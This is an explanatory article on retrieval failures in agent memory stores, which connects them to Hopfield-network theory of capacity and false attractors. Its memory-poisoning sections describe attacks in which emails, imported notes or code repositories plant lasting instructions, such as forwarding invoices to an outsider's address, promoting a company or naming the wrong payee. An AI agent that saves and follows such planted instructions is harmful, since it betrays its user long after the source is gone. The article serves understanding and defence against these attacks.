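# Spurious retrieval and poisoning in similarity-based memory for language model agents

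## What is similarity-based memory, and how can it fail?

Similarity-based memory lets a language model agent use information from past sessions by retrieving stored items that resemble the current request. An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, reads a request, decides what to do and does it with tools such as a browser or a payment system. The model works only from the text in its prompt, which is normally nearly empty at the start of a new session, so anything it needs from earlier sessions must be stored and retrieved. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists vector search and similarity matching among the ways that popular frameworks such as Mem0 and MemOS retrieve stored information.

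Similarity is only a rough guide to relevance, so similarity-based memory can return an item that looks right but does not apply. An outsider who gets a false item into storage may also influence the agent's behavior weeks later.

### One agent, two sessions

Suppose an agent keeps the books for a small firm. The owner asks it to pay an invoice from a supplier, Harlow Print. The agent assumes the amount is in pounds, the owner corrects it, and before the session closes the agent writes a note that Harlow Print bills in euros. That note is a record, one stored item of memory. Other records might describe a past task or hold a passage from a document.

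The software passes the note to an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network is trained so that texts with similar meanings get nearby embeddings, even if they share no words. The embedding and its text go into a vector store, a database that holds embeddings and returns the records closest to a query. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, cuts notes into small chunks and searches them by embeddings, keywords or both, according to its manual page *Memory search*. In the page's example of a match on meaning alone, the query "gateway host" finds a note about "the machine running OpenClaw".

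On Thursday the owner opens a new session and asks the agent to pay the Harlow Print invoice that came that morning. The same embedding model turns this request into a query embedding, and the vector store finds the nearest records. Their text goes into the prompt alongside the request, and the model pays in euros. The model itself has not changed since Monday. A line of retrieved text changed its behavior, and a wrong line could have done so too.

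Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, put this cycle into two equations. Let $x_t$ be the request that opens session $t$, $\tau_t$ the transcript of that session, and $M_t$ the state of memory once it is over:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $\rho$ is the search, and $c_t$ is the text it puts before the request. $U$ is the write operation, which may extract facts from the transcript, merge them with older ones or link them together. The transcript includes whatever the agent read, such as emails and web pages, so the input to $U$ can include text written by strangers.

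### What the store compares

Closeness usually means cosine similarity. For a query embedding $q$ and a record embedding $r$, it is

$$\cos(q, r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\|q\|\,\|r\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator is the product of their vector lengths, so only direction affects the result. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the invented ones below have three. Each has a vector length of 3, so each similarity is the dot product divided by 9. The query, Thursday's request, is (2, 2, 1).

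| Record | Embedding | Dot product | Similarity | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Harlow Print bills in euros | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 0.89 | yes |
| B. Marsh Stationery invoices need a second signature | (2, 2, −1) | 7 | 0.78 | no |
| C. Harlow Print delivers on Tuesdays | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.67 | no |
| D. The Wi-Fi router is in the back office | (2, −2, 1) | 1 | 0.11 | no |

Top-k retrieval returns the k most similar records. With k = 2, it returns A and B, although B concerns a different supplier. The model may ignore B because the supplier's name is different, in which case the mistake only makes the prompt a few words longer. Or it may apply B and hold up the payment to look for a second signature. A similarity threshold of 0.8, which excludes records that score lower, would have returned only A.

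Top-k retrieval and a threshold differ more when nothing in memory is relevant. Suppose the owner asks the agent to book a table for lunch, and the embedding of that request is (−1, 2, 2). The similarities are now 0.44 for A, 0 for B, −0.33 for C and −0.44 for D. Top-2 retrieval still returns A and B, because top-k retrieval always returns k records if the store holds that many, even when the best match is poor. The threshold correctly returns nothing.

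Thresholds bring trouble of their own. At 0.9 the store would have withheld A from Thursday's request. And if Harlow Print switches to pounds on Wednesday and nobody tells the agent, A still scores 0.89 and comes back as before, since the formula has no term for whether a record is still true. Designers often set both limits at once. *Configuration Reference*, the settings page of an open-source memory plugin, lists defaults of at most ten records and a minimum vector score of 0.3. In the invoice example those settings would let A, B and C through. (The same threshold can be strict with one embedding model and lax with another, because models spread their scores differently.)

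B is a competitor, meaning a record close enough to the query to be retrieved in place of the right one. If the owner had phrased the request a little differently, B might have scored higher than A, and a search with k = 1 would have returned only B. Some records, which researchers call hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries.

A vector store is a type of key-value memory, which compares a query with stored keys and returns the values attached to them. In a vector store, the keys are embeddings and the values are texts, and each text is returned whole. Other key-value memories return a weighted mix of values, giving the most weight to those whose keys are closest to the query. These memories can fail in a way that a plain vector store cannot, because a mix of two values may not correspond to anything that was stored.

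Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, applies the same search to a collection of documents. The system fetches passages and places them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. Hu and colleagues find that RAG and agent memory share most of their parts. The older distinction was that RAG reads from a static collection maintained outside the agent, while an agent's memory grows out of its own actions. They think this boundary has blurred, since some papers on "memory" test their systems on document questions and some papers on RAG describe agents that learn. The old distinction is still useful for studying failure. Researchers can learn a good deal from experiments on a document store about which records a search returns, but much less about how a bad record gets written, because in many such experiments they put it there themselves.

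### What the records hold, and when the model sees them

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort an agent's lasting records into three types. Factual records state something about the user or the world, like the note on euros. Experience records say what the agent did on an earlier task and how it turned out. Procedural records hold steps for the agent to load and follow when a matching task comes up, such as a monthly routine for closing the accounts. Dash and colleagues rate procedural records as the most consequential target for an attacker because they directly govern what the agent does. A wrong step in the monthly routine can do more harm than a wrong currency on one line of a payment, because the agent repeats it every month.

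*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a recent turn towards "skills", which are procedures in readable files that different agents and models can share. An agent may therefore follow a skill that came from work it had no part in.

Stored experiences and procedures can both cause harm without an attacker, because a lesson from one task may not fit the next. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) calls this harm memory-induced degradation. Its WikiTrace system links each lesson to the evidence behind it, so that the agent can check during a task whether the lesson applies.

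All of this assumes that the agent searches its memory, but some well-known products don't search theirs, or don't search the most important part. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the manual page for Hermes Agent, describes a main store of at most 2,200 characters, typically 8 to 15 entries, and a smaller profile of the user. The software copies both into the prompt when a session starts, so the memory tool has no command for reading them. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a partly similar design. At the start of every conversation, the software loads the user's instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit comes first, of an index of the agent's own notes. The agent opens the detailed notes listed in the index when it decides it needs them.

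Similarity plays no part in what such a product loads at the start. An agent that kept the four records above in this way would have the location of the router in its prompt while it paid Harlow Print. It could never retrieve the wrong record, since it retrieves nothing, but every inapplicable record would always be in its prompt, and no similarity threshold would help. In OpenClaw, according to Dash and colleagues, the agent sees the contents of memory only when it calls the search tool. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first arrangement unconditional incorporation and the second conditional incorporation. A result about one should not be treated as a result about the other.

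### Writing, retrieval and use

A record can do good or harm only after the agent writes it to memory, a search returns it, and the model acts on it.

Writing to memory fails more often, and in more ordinary ways, than the literature on attacks might suggest. Nous Research traces most complaints of forgetfulness to sessions in which the model said it would remember something but never called the memory tool, which small models do often. Its developers also withdrew a command for replacing entries because models used it to change one detail and erased the other facts in the same record. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes into memory. Someone may explicitly tell the agent to store something, or a standing instruction may leave the model to save whatever seems important. The software may have the model summarise a long conversation before the text outgrows the prompt, or the agent may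 turn a finished task into a procedure. On every route except the explicit order, the model decides what the record says, which adds risk because it can write something broader, vaguer or more confident than what it read.

At the retrieval stage, the search may return a record that does not apply or miss one that does. It can miss a record even when the store holds the right text word for word. Yang and colleagues inspected one run with Graphiti, a memory system that keeps a graph of entities and relations beside the original text. The text they had planted was stored intact, but the search returned only facts from the graph, and those facts did not include the planted text.

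After retrieval, the model can still overlook a bad record, or weigh it against the request and set it aside. In the same experiments, with four of the five memory systems, the model did what the attacker wanted in only about a quarter of the sessions where the planted text was retrieved.

Papers use "attack success rate" for different stages of an attack, so a high rate in one paper and a low rate in another may not conflict. In Dash and colleagues, it is the share of attempts that get the attacker's instruction written into memory. In *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), it is the share of retained instructions that the agent follows in a later session. Yang and colleagues use it for success in the session in which the bad text first arrives, and call the later effect "behavioral reach".

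### Accident and intent

Spurious retrieval happens when the memory returns a record that does not apply to the query, without anyone having intended it to. For example, it might return the second-signature rule for Marsh Stationery when the agent is handling a Harlow Print invoice. A spurious retrieval becomes a false trigger if it changes what the agent says or does, such as by making it delay the payment.

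Memory poisoning means deliberately putting a false or harmful record into memory to influence later behaviour. The assistant then treats the record as a legitimate preference of the user (Microsoft, 2026). Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found links in email traffic that contained 50 distinct attempts to make AI assistants remember a company favourably. The attempts came from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves. The figure includes attempts whether or not they worked, and Microsoft notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

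The two problems look alike at retrieval. A planted record comes back for the same reason as any other, because its embedding is close to the query, and cosine similarity carries no information about who wrote it. The problems differ when the record is written, in whether its author had the right to set a rule. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an expense report. The firm's own record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse. In one session, the agent reads an instruction in an imported note to name a different company in future summaries, and saves it as a default rule. The note is then removed, but when the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent still names the wrong company in an otherwise correct and complete document. The note's author was entitled to supply information but not to set rules. If the user had really expressed this preference, the agent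 would have been right to save and apply it through the same steps.

The removal of the note also separates poisoning from ordinary prompt injection, in which instructions inside a message, web page or document get the model to act against its user's wishes. Yang and colleagues describe an email that falsely reports a preference for forwarding invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference may leak every later one, long after the email has gone from its prompt. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, similarly distinguishes poisoning a single thread of messages from poisoning memory. MITRE's *Memory* defines memory poisoning by changes that persist into future chat sessions.

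*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software security non-profit OWASP, also treats persistence as the central problem and describes a real case. Researchers at Cisco found that a code repository could alter Claude Code's persistent memory once a developer had approved the installation of its dependencies. That single approval could affect the agent's behaviour in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability after Cisco reported it.

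Xie and colleagues point out that the attacker need not be present when the harm occurs or know what the user will ask. Not knowing the request does not hinder retrieval if the software loads every record at the start of a session. In a similarity-based store, however, the planted record has to be closer to a request the attacker has never seen than the legitimate records around it are.

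## What does associative-memory theory say about capacity and false memories?

Theorists studied how stored memories compete to match a cue decades before agents had vector stores. Their best understood model is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield published in 1982. The network is an associative memory, which means that it can usually recover a whole stored pattern from a partial or damaged copy. Sometimes it returns a pattern that was never stored, and theorists can predict fairly precisely when this happens.

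Associative memory predates Hopfield's work, as Shun'ichi Amari, William Little and others had described related networks by the early 1970s. *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, a textbook chapter (Dehghani, 2026), credits Hopfield with recasting recall as a physical system moving toward lower energy, which let physicists apply their methods to the problem.

### How the network stores and recalls a pattern

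The network has $N$ neurons, each in state +1 or −1. A pattern is a list of $N$ such values, and $\xi_i^\mu$ is the value of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. To store $P$ patterns, the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, sets the weight between each pair of neurons to

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\xi_i^1 \xi_j^1 + \xi_i^2 \xi_j^2 + \dots + \xi_i^P \xi_j^P}{N}$$

Each weight connects two neurons. Each stored pattern raises the weight by $1/N$ if the two neurons agree and lowers it by $1/N$ if they differ. All the patterns share the same weights, and each pattern is spread over all of them, so no single weight contains a readable copy of any pattern.

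Recall starts by setting the neurons to the cue. The network then updates one neuron at a time. It adds up the states of the other neurons, multiplied by their weights, and gives the neuron the sign of the total:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} s_j, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sgn}(h_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the current state of neuron $i$, and $h_i$ is its field. Eight neurons and two patterns are enough to see it work:

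| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern 2 | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Cue | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

Neurons 1 and 2 agree in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2/8, or 0.25. Neuron 1 differs from neurons 7 and 8 in both patterns, so those weights are −0.25. Its other weights cancel to zero. The cue is pattern 1 with the first value wrong. The field on neuron 1 is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so it switches to +, which restores pattern 1. The other seven neurons keep their values in any update order.

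Hopfield's energy function explains why this process always stops:

$$E(s) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij} s_i s_j$$

When neuron $i$ flips, the energy changes by $2 s_i h_i$, where $s_i$ is its old value. A neuron flips only if its old value and its field have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy. In the example, the energy falls from −1.5 to −3. Because the network has a finite number of states, the flips must eventually stop. The state where they stop is an attractor, and the set of cues that lead there is the attractor's basin.

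This proof holds for any set of patterns, random or not. It requires symmetric weights and neurons to be updated one at a time, since a network that updates them all at once can alternate between two states forever. It guarantees only that the network settles in a stable state, which may be the wrong memory or no memory at all.

A second way to write the energy shows where the resting places are. The overlap $m^\mu$ between the current state and pattern $\mu$ is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they agree on half the neurons and −1 if they are opposites. Apart from a constant,

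$$E(s) = -\frac{N}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} (m^\mu)^2$$

The network's energy is low wherever its state strongly resembles a stored pattern. Dehghani simulated a network of 400 neurons holding 18 random patterns and flipped 28% of the neurons in one of them. The damaged copy had an overlap of 0.44 with the original, and the network restored it completely.

### Signal and crosstalk

Recall goes wrong because the patterns share weights. Suppose the network is already in pattern 1. It stays there if the field on each neuron has the same sign as the neuron's correct value, so that the product of the two is positive. Substituting the Hebbian weights gives

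$$\xi_i^1 h_i = \frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=2}^{P}\sum_{j \neq i} \xi_i^1 \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu \xi_j^1$$

The first term is the signal from pattern 1 and is very nearly 1. The double sum is the crosstalk from the other patterns and has $(P-1)(N-1)$ terms. If each value in each pattern is an independent coin flip, each term is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The terms average zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add. After division by $N^2$, the variance of the crosstalk is about $P/N$.

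With many terms the crosstalk is close to a bell curve. A neuron flips away from its correct value when the crosstalk falls below −1, which happens with probability

$$\Pr(\text{error}) \approx \Phi\left(-\sqrt{N/P}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a network of 1,000 neurons this gives:

| Patterns stored | Load $P/N$ | Error probability per neuron | Expected errors in one pattern | Expected errors in all patterns |
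|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.036 | 0.000007% | 0.00007 | 0.002 |
| 72 | 0.072 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 7 |
| 138 | 0.138 | 0.36% | 3.6 | 490 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 1.3% | 13 | 2,500 |

At the load in the last row, the network has lost all its memories, even though the estimate looks tolerable. The estimate assumes that a neuron's neighbours are all still correct. Once a few neurons flip, the state matches pattern 1 less well, so the signal weakens, the crosstalk grows, and more neurons flip.

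Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, accounted for this feedback using methods from the physics of disordered magnets and found that memory survives up to a load of about 0.14. The equations Dehghani gives for their theory put the limit near 0.138. At that load, the feedback raises the variance of the crosstalk from 0.138 to about 0.205, and the network settles with about 1.6% of its neurons wrong, rather than the 0.4% given by the simple estimate. Beyond the limit, the equations have no solution in which the state still resembles the pattern. All the memories fail at about the same load, although the collapse is less abrupt in a finite network.

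### Capacity depends on the standard

The figure 0.138N, often quoted as the capacity of a Hopfield network, allows a few errors in every recalled pattern. In *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987), Robert McEliece and colleagues required exact recall.

The simple estimate is good enough to show where their formula comes from, because exact recall leaves no errors to feed back. The probability of a large deviation falls roughly as $e^{-N/2P}$. Storing $P$ patterns creates $NP$ chances for an error, a number that grows almost as fast as $N^2$. To keep all of them correct, $e^{-N/2P}$ must be smaller than about $1/N^2$, which means

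$$P < \frac{N}{4 \ln N}$$

If only a given pattern has to be perfect, there are just $N$ chances for an error, and the limit doubles to $N/(2 \ln N)$. A network of 1,000 neurons therefore has several capacities:

| Standard | Formula | Patterns for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall with a few errors | 0.138N | 138 |
| Exact recall of a given pattern | N/(2 ln N) | 72 |
| Exact recall of every pattern | N/(4 ln N) | 36 |
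| Exact recall of every pattern from cues with 10% of neurons wrong | 0.64 × N/(4 ln N) | 23 |

The last row uses a factor of $(1-2\delta)^2$ for cues in which a fraction $\delta$ of the neurons is wrong. Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025) give this factor for one-step recall in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*. When a quarter of the neurons are wrong, capacity drops to 9.

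Early proofs covered random errors in the cue. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, proved that below $N/(4 \ln N)$ patterns the basins are large enough to correct a fixed fraction of arbitrary errors, including errors chosen to do the most harm.

Published estimates for the first row differ slightly. Hopfield estimated 0.15N from simulations, and Bhattacharjee and Martin cite a refined calculation that gave 0.144N. Dehghani reports a corrected version of that calculation that gives 0.1382N, so 138 is the better figure for 1,000 neurons.

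Much of the limit comes from the Hebbian rule. Pham (2026) recounts in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1988 that the best possible weights could hold $2N$ random patterns. In *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained each neuron so that the input from the other neurons carried the same information as the correct value. A network of 100 neurons then held about 1.59 patterns per neuron, fairly close to Gardner's limit. But their capacity test started the network in a stored pattern and checked whether it stayed there, which is easier than recovering the pattern from a damaged cue.

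Damaging the weights reduces capacity less than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and Martin calculate that deleting a random 10% of the weights lowers capacity by 10%. Reversing the sign of a random 10% lowers it by 36%, and rounding every weight to a single bit that records only its sign lowers it by almost exactly the same amount. Random noise added to the weights acts like extra stored patterns. If each pattern adds +1 or −1 to a weight, noise with a mean square of 20 does as much harm as 20 more patterns. These results cover a single update, so they leave out the feedback that makes an overloaded network collapse. The simulations also used only 10 to 40 neurons.

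### Three kinds of false memory

A spurious attractor is a resting state that matches no stored pattern. The simplest kind is a stored pattern with every sign reversed. The energy depends on the square of each overlap, so an overlap of −1 gives the same energy as an overlap of 1. This is why Amit and colleagues count $2P$ stable states for $P$ memories.

Mixtures are more troublesome. Take three random patterns and give each neuron the value that at least two of them share:

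$$s_i = \operatorname{sgn}(\xi_i^1 + \xi_i^2 + \xi_i^3)$$

The mixture differs from pattern 1 only where the other two patterns both disagree with it, which happens at a quarter of the neurons. It therefore agrees with pattern 1 at three quarters of them, an overlap of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The same is true for patterns 2 and 3. With few patterns in memory, the field on neuron $i$ is about $\frac{1}{2}(\xi_i^1 + \xi_i^2 + \xi_i^3)$. Its sign is the majority value, so each neuron keeps its value and the network stays in the mixture, even though the mixture is not one of the stored patterns.

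Larger odd numbers of patterns can mix in the same way. With an even number, the vote is tied at some neurons, so nothing keeps the states of those neurons stable.

Mixtures are more fragile than true memories. In a three-pattern mixture, the field at three quarters of the neurons has strength 1/2, compared with 1 in a stored pattern, so less crosstalk can break the mixture up. Its energy is about −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a stored pattern. Mixtures are also less stable under random disturbance during recall, which physicists add by letting neurons sometimes take the wrong sign, at a rate set by a "temperature". In a second analysis, Amit and colleagues found that stored patterns are stable below a certain temperature, but that mixtures become stable only below about 46% of it. Between the two temperatures, a lightly loaded network has stable memories but no stable mixtures.

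The third kind has no substantial overlap with any single pattern. Physicists call these states glassy, after spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms freeze into an irregular arrangement. Glassy states come from the combined crosstalk of many patterns, and they remain when the network is overloaded. Dehghani notes that the energy landscape above capacity is still full of valleys. An overloaded network still settles as quickly as before, but into states that no longer correspond to any one memory.

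True memories can be recognised by their low energy only when the network stores few patterns. According to Amit and colleagues, the stored patterns are the lowest-energy states only below about 0.05N, or 50 patterns in a network of 1,000 neurons. Between 50 and 138 patterns, the network can still recall them, but some false states have lower energy. In 1983, Hopfield proposed "unlearning" false memories by letting the network settle by itself and then raising the energy of the states it reached. Pham describes the procedure as computationally demanding and only partly effective.

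### Patterns that resemble each other

All the capacity figures above assume random, independent patterns. Under this assumption, crosstalk stays small because its terms have random signs and mostly cancel. If the patterns resemble each other, the terms add up instead of canceling.

Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons stores four patterns, each made by copying the same template and flipping a random 15% of its values. Any two patterns then have an overlap of about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. When the network is in pattern 1, it differs from the template at 150 or so neurons. At each of these, the other three patterns usually have the template's value, and each one that does contributes a crosstalk of 0.49 towards it. All three do so at about 61% of these neurons ($0.85^3$), where their combined crosstalk of 1.47 outweighs pattern 1's signal of 1. Roughly 92 neurons are therefore ready to flip, nearly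 all of them among those that distinguish pattern 1 from the other three. The network drifts towards the template, even though the template was not one of the stored patterns.

Four patterns have caused this in a network that could hold 138 random ones. *Simplicial Hopfield Networks* (Burns and Fukai, 2023) puts the capacity of a classical network with N neurons at about 0.14N random patterns, and lower for correlated ones. Pham calls classical networks poorly suited to natural data, which is usually correlated.

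Whether the drift counts as a failure depends on what the memory is for. Recent work has found that a network overloaded with samples from a structured source can form attractors near samples it has never stored, while the stored ones remain retrievable. Pham found a related effect in diffusion models, the neural networks that many image generators use to turn random noise into pictures step by step. In the simplest experiment, a model trained on 2 points from a circle reproduced those points. With 9 training points, it also produced points that were not in the data, and with 1,000 it learned the whole circle.

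In tests on four sets of images, an output counted as spurious if it had close copies among the model's other outputs but none in the training data. The share of spurious images rose and then fell as the training set grew, peaking at the boundary between copying and generalising. Spurious images also had large basins of attraction, and the basins of memorised images shrank towards the same size as the training set grew. A plausible blend of stored examples is welcome when generating pictures, but it is a false memory when someone is looking up which currency a supplier bills in.

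### Dense associative memories

In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield found a way to reduce crosstalk by changing the energy function. Their dense associative memory replaces the square of the overlap with a function $F$ that can grow faster:

$$E(s) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} F\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i^\mu s_i\right)$$

With $F(x) = x^2$, this is the Hopfield network again. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the sum inside $F$ is 1,000 for a perfect match and typically about 32 for an unrelated random pattern. After squaring, the match contributes about 1,000 times as much as one unrelated pattern. After cubing, it contributes about 30,000 times as much, so it takes many more unrelated patterns to outweigh it.

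For $F(x) = x^n$, the capacity grows as $N^{n-1}$. If a given random pattern has to come back without any error, Dehghani's formula is

$$P_{\max} \approx \frac{N^{n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln N}$$

where the double exclamation mark means the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. For 1,000 neurons this gives 72 patterns when $n = 2$, about 24,000 when $n = 3$ and about 4.8 million when $n = 4$. False memories weaken as well. The three-pattern mixture has three quarters of the depth of a stored pattern in the classical network, but only three eighths when $n = 3$ and three sixteenths when $n = 4$. For odd $n$, reversed patterns stop being attractors, because the odd power of a negative overlap is negative.

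Mete Demircigil and colleagues went further in 2017 with $F(x) = e^x$. They proved that the number of random patterns stored can then grow exponentially with the number of neurons $N$, up to about $2^{N/2}$ if each pattern only has to be stable. For 1,000 neurons, that is a 151-digit number. The limit is lower if the network must also correct damaged cues.

This capacity requires more storage. A cubic memory built from weights needs one weight for every group of three neurons, or about 166 million for 1,000 neurons, while the classical network needs about half a million. Burns and Fukai show that capacity grows in proportion to the number of connections. The alternative is to store the patterns in an explicit list, which grows with each pattern added.

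Dense memories also lose a larger share of their capacity when the cue is poor. For cues with a fraction $\delta$ of the neurons wrong, Bhattacharjee and Martin multiply capacity by $(1-2\delta)^{2(n-1)}$. With 10% of the cue wrong, 64% of the capacity remains for $n = 2$, 41% for $n = 3$ and 26% for $n = 4$. The dense networks still have far more capacity because they start with so much more.

### The softmax update

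The patterns so far have been lists of +1 and −1. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues introduced a version for lists of ordinary numbers, such as embeddings. Its update replaces the current state $x$ with a weighted average of all the stored patterns:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} w_\mu\, \xi^\mu, \qquad w_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta\, \xi^\mu \cdot x}}{\sum_{\nu} e^{\beta\, \xi^\nu \cdot x}}$$

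The weights are computed with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. $\beta$ sets how sharply they concentrate on the best match. Transformers, the networks inside large language models, use the same formula in their attention layers. A single memory update is identical to attention if the keys and the values are both the stored patterns. Dehghani cautions that a full transformer usually has different keys and values, and that it does not repeat the update until the result settles.

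The four invented embeddings of the bookkeeping example, scaled to length 1, can serve as the patterns, with Thursday's request as the cue. After one update the weights are:

| $\beta$ | A. Bills in euros | B. Second signature | C. Delivers on Tuesdays | D. Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 28.4% | 25.4% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 69.5% | 22.9% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

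Repeating the update at $\beta = 10$ brings the state close to A, whose weight rises to about 94%. At $\beta = 1$ the state ends up near the average of all four patterns, which is useless as a memory. Ramsauer and colleagues also described an intermediate case, a metastable state that averages a group of similar patterns. This is the continuous analogue of the mixture states in the classical network.

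Whether a pattern keeps an attractor of its own depends on its separation from the others. Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks*, use Ramsauer's definition:

$$\Delta_\mu = \xi^\mu \cdot \xi^\mu - \max_{\nu \neq \mu}\, \xi^\mu \cdot \xi^\nu$$

This is the pattern's similarity to itself minus its similarity to its nearest neighbour. For A it is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

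Two patterns of length 1 are enough to show how a merger happens. Let their cosine similarity be $c$, so that their separation is $1 - c$, and let $t$ be the difference between their weights. A resting state has to satisfy

$$t = \tanh\left(\frac{\beta(1-c)}{2}\, t\right)$$

The equal average of the two patterns, $t = 0$, is always a solution. Others exist only if $\beta(1-c)$ is greater than 2. Below 2, the average is the only attractor, so every cue converges to it, even an exact copy of one of the patterns. At $\beta = 10$, this happens to any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

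Softmax retrieves even well-separated patterns only approximately, because it never gives any pattern a weight of exactly zero. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model*, link the model's sensitivity to noisy queries to the weight it spreads over implausible patterns. They replace softmax with sparsemax, which sets small weights to zero. Santos and colleagues then proved that with sparsemax a pattern is an exact resting state if its separation is at least $1/\beta$ and it is not a blend of the others. In the example, sparsemax at $\beta = 10$ returns A exactly after one update, whereas softmax returns the 70–23–7 blend. A higher $\beta$ brings softmax closer to this result. In the limit, softmax picks the pattern with the largest dot product, as a vector store does with embeddings of equal length and k = 1, so it retrieves the wrong pattern whenever the cue is closer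 to that pattern.

The continuous memory can also hold exponentially many patterns. Santos and colleagues prove that with exact recall the number can grow by a factor of about 1.15 for each added dimension. Their proof assumes the patterns are equally spaced on a sphere, and a companion result assumes they are placed there at random. Both arrangements keep neighbours well apart. The separation condition applies to each pattern in any set, however the patterns are arranged, and it does not depend on how much capacity is left. Two patterns with a cosine similarity of 0.95 need a $\beta$ above 40 to stay distinct under softmax, even if the memory holds nothing else.

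## How much of that theory applies to a vector store?

Only part of the theory applies, because a Hopfield network adds all its patterns into one set of weights, while a vector store stores each record separately. The two still have a good deal in common. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues) breaks recall into three operations: similarity scores each stored pattern against the cue, separation exaggerates the differences between the scores, and projection turns the result into an output.

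Rearranging the Hebbian formula shows these steps in the classical network. Apart from a small correction, the field on neuron $i$ is

$$h_i \approx \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} m^\mu\, \xi_i^\mu$$

In a classical Hopfield network, every stored pattern influences each neuron in proportion to the pattern's overlap with the current state. Crosstalk builds up because no step separates strong matches from weak ones. Dense memories separate them by applying a power or an exponential to the overlap scores. A vector store does so by keeping only the k best records, and it returns the text attached to them.

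### Shared weights and separate records

Storing a new pattern in a Hopfield network changes weights that the older patterns depend on, whereas adding a record to a vector store leaves the existing records unchanged. The similarity between record A (Harlow Print bills in euros) and Thursday's request depends only on their two embeddings, so it stays at 0.89 whether the store holds four records or four million.

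A competing entry can still push entry A out of the results, but it doesn't change A, and deleting the competitor brings A back. In a Hebbian network, one could also subtract an unwanted pattern from the weights, but only with an exact copy of it.

The network of 1,000 neurons drifted away from the four similar patterns in the previous section towards their common template. Nearest-neighbour search can still tell the same four patterns apart. If 10% of the values in pattern 1 are wrong, the damaged copy has an overlap of 0.8 with pattern 1 and only about 0.39 with each of the others.

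Exact search can return only stored records. Large stores often use approximate search, which saves time by skipping most of the comparisons. It may miss the nearest record, but it still returns only stored records.

The software can damage records by itself, though. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source agent memory that can reduce the precision of embeddings from 32 bits per number to as few as 2 as records fall out of use. In a test on 929 facts, half the embeddings kept full precision, 30% had 4 bits per number and 20% had 2. Searches then found, on average, 68% of the ten records they should have returned. The released version keeps full precision by default.

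### Nearest-neighbour search as a limit

The softmax update approaches nearest-neighbour search as its sharpness $\beta$ grows. Suppose three records score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.30 against a query. Each record's weight is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$, so the ratio of the second weight to the first is $e^{-0.02\beta}$, which falls towards zero as $\beta$ grows.

| Sharpness $\beta$ | Record scoring 0.90 | Record scoring 0.88 | Record scoring 0.30 |
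|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 45.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.0% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

At a sharpness of $\beta = 10$, the third record has almost no weight, but the output is still a nearly even blend of the other two. If one is about euros and the other about pounds, the blend is a vector between the two, with no text attached. To put at least 99% of the weight on the better of two records, $\beta$ has to be at least $\ln 99$ divided by the gap between their scores, which is about 230 for a gap of 0.02 and about 8 for a gap of 0.58.

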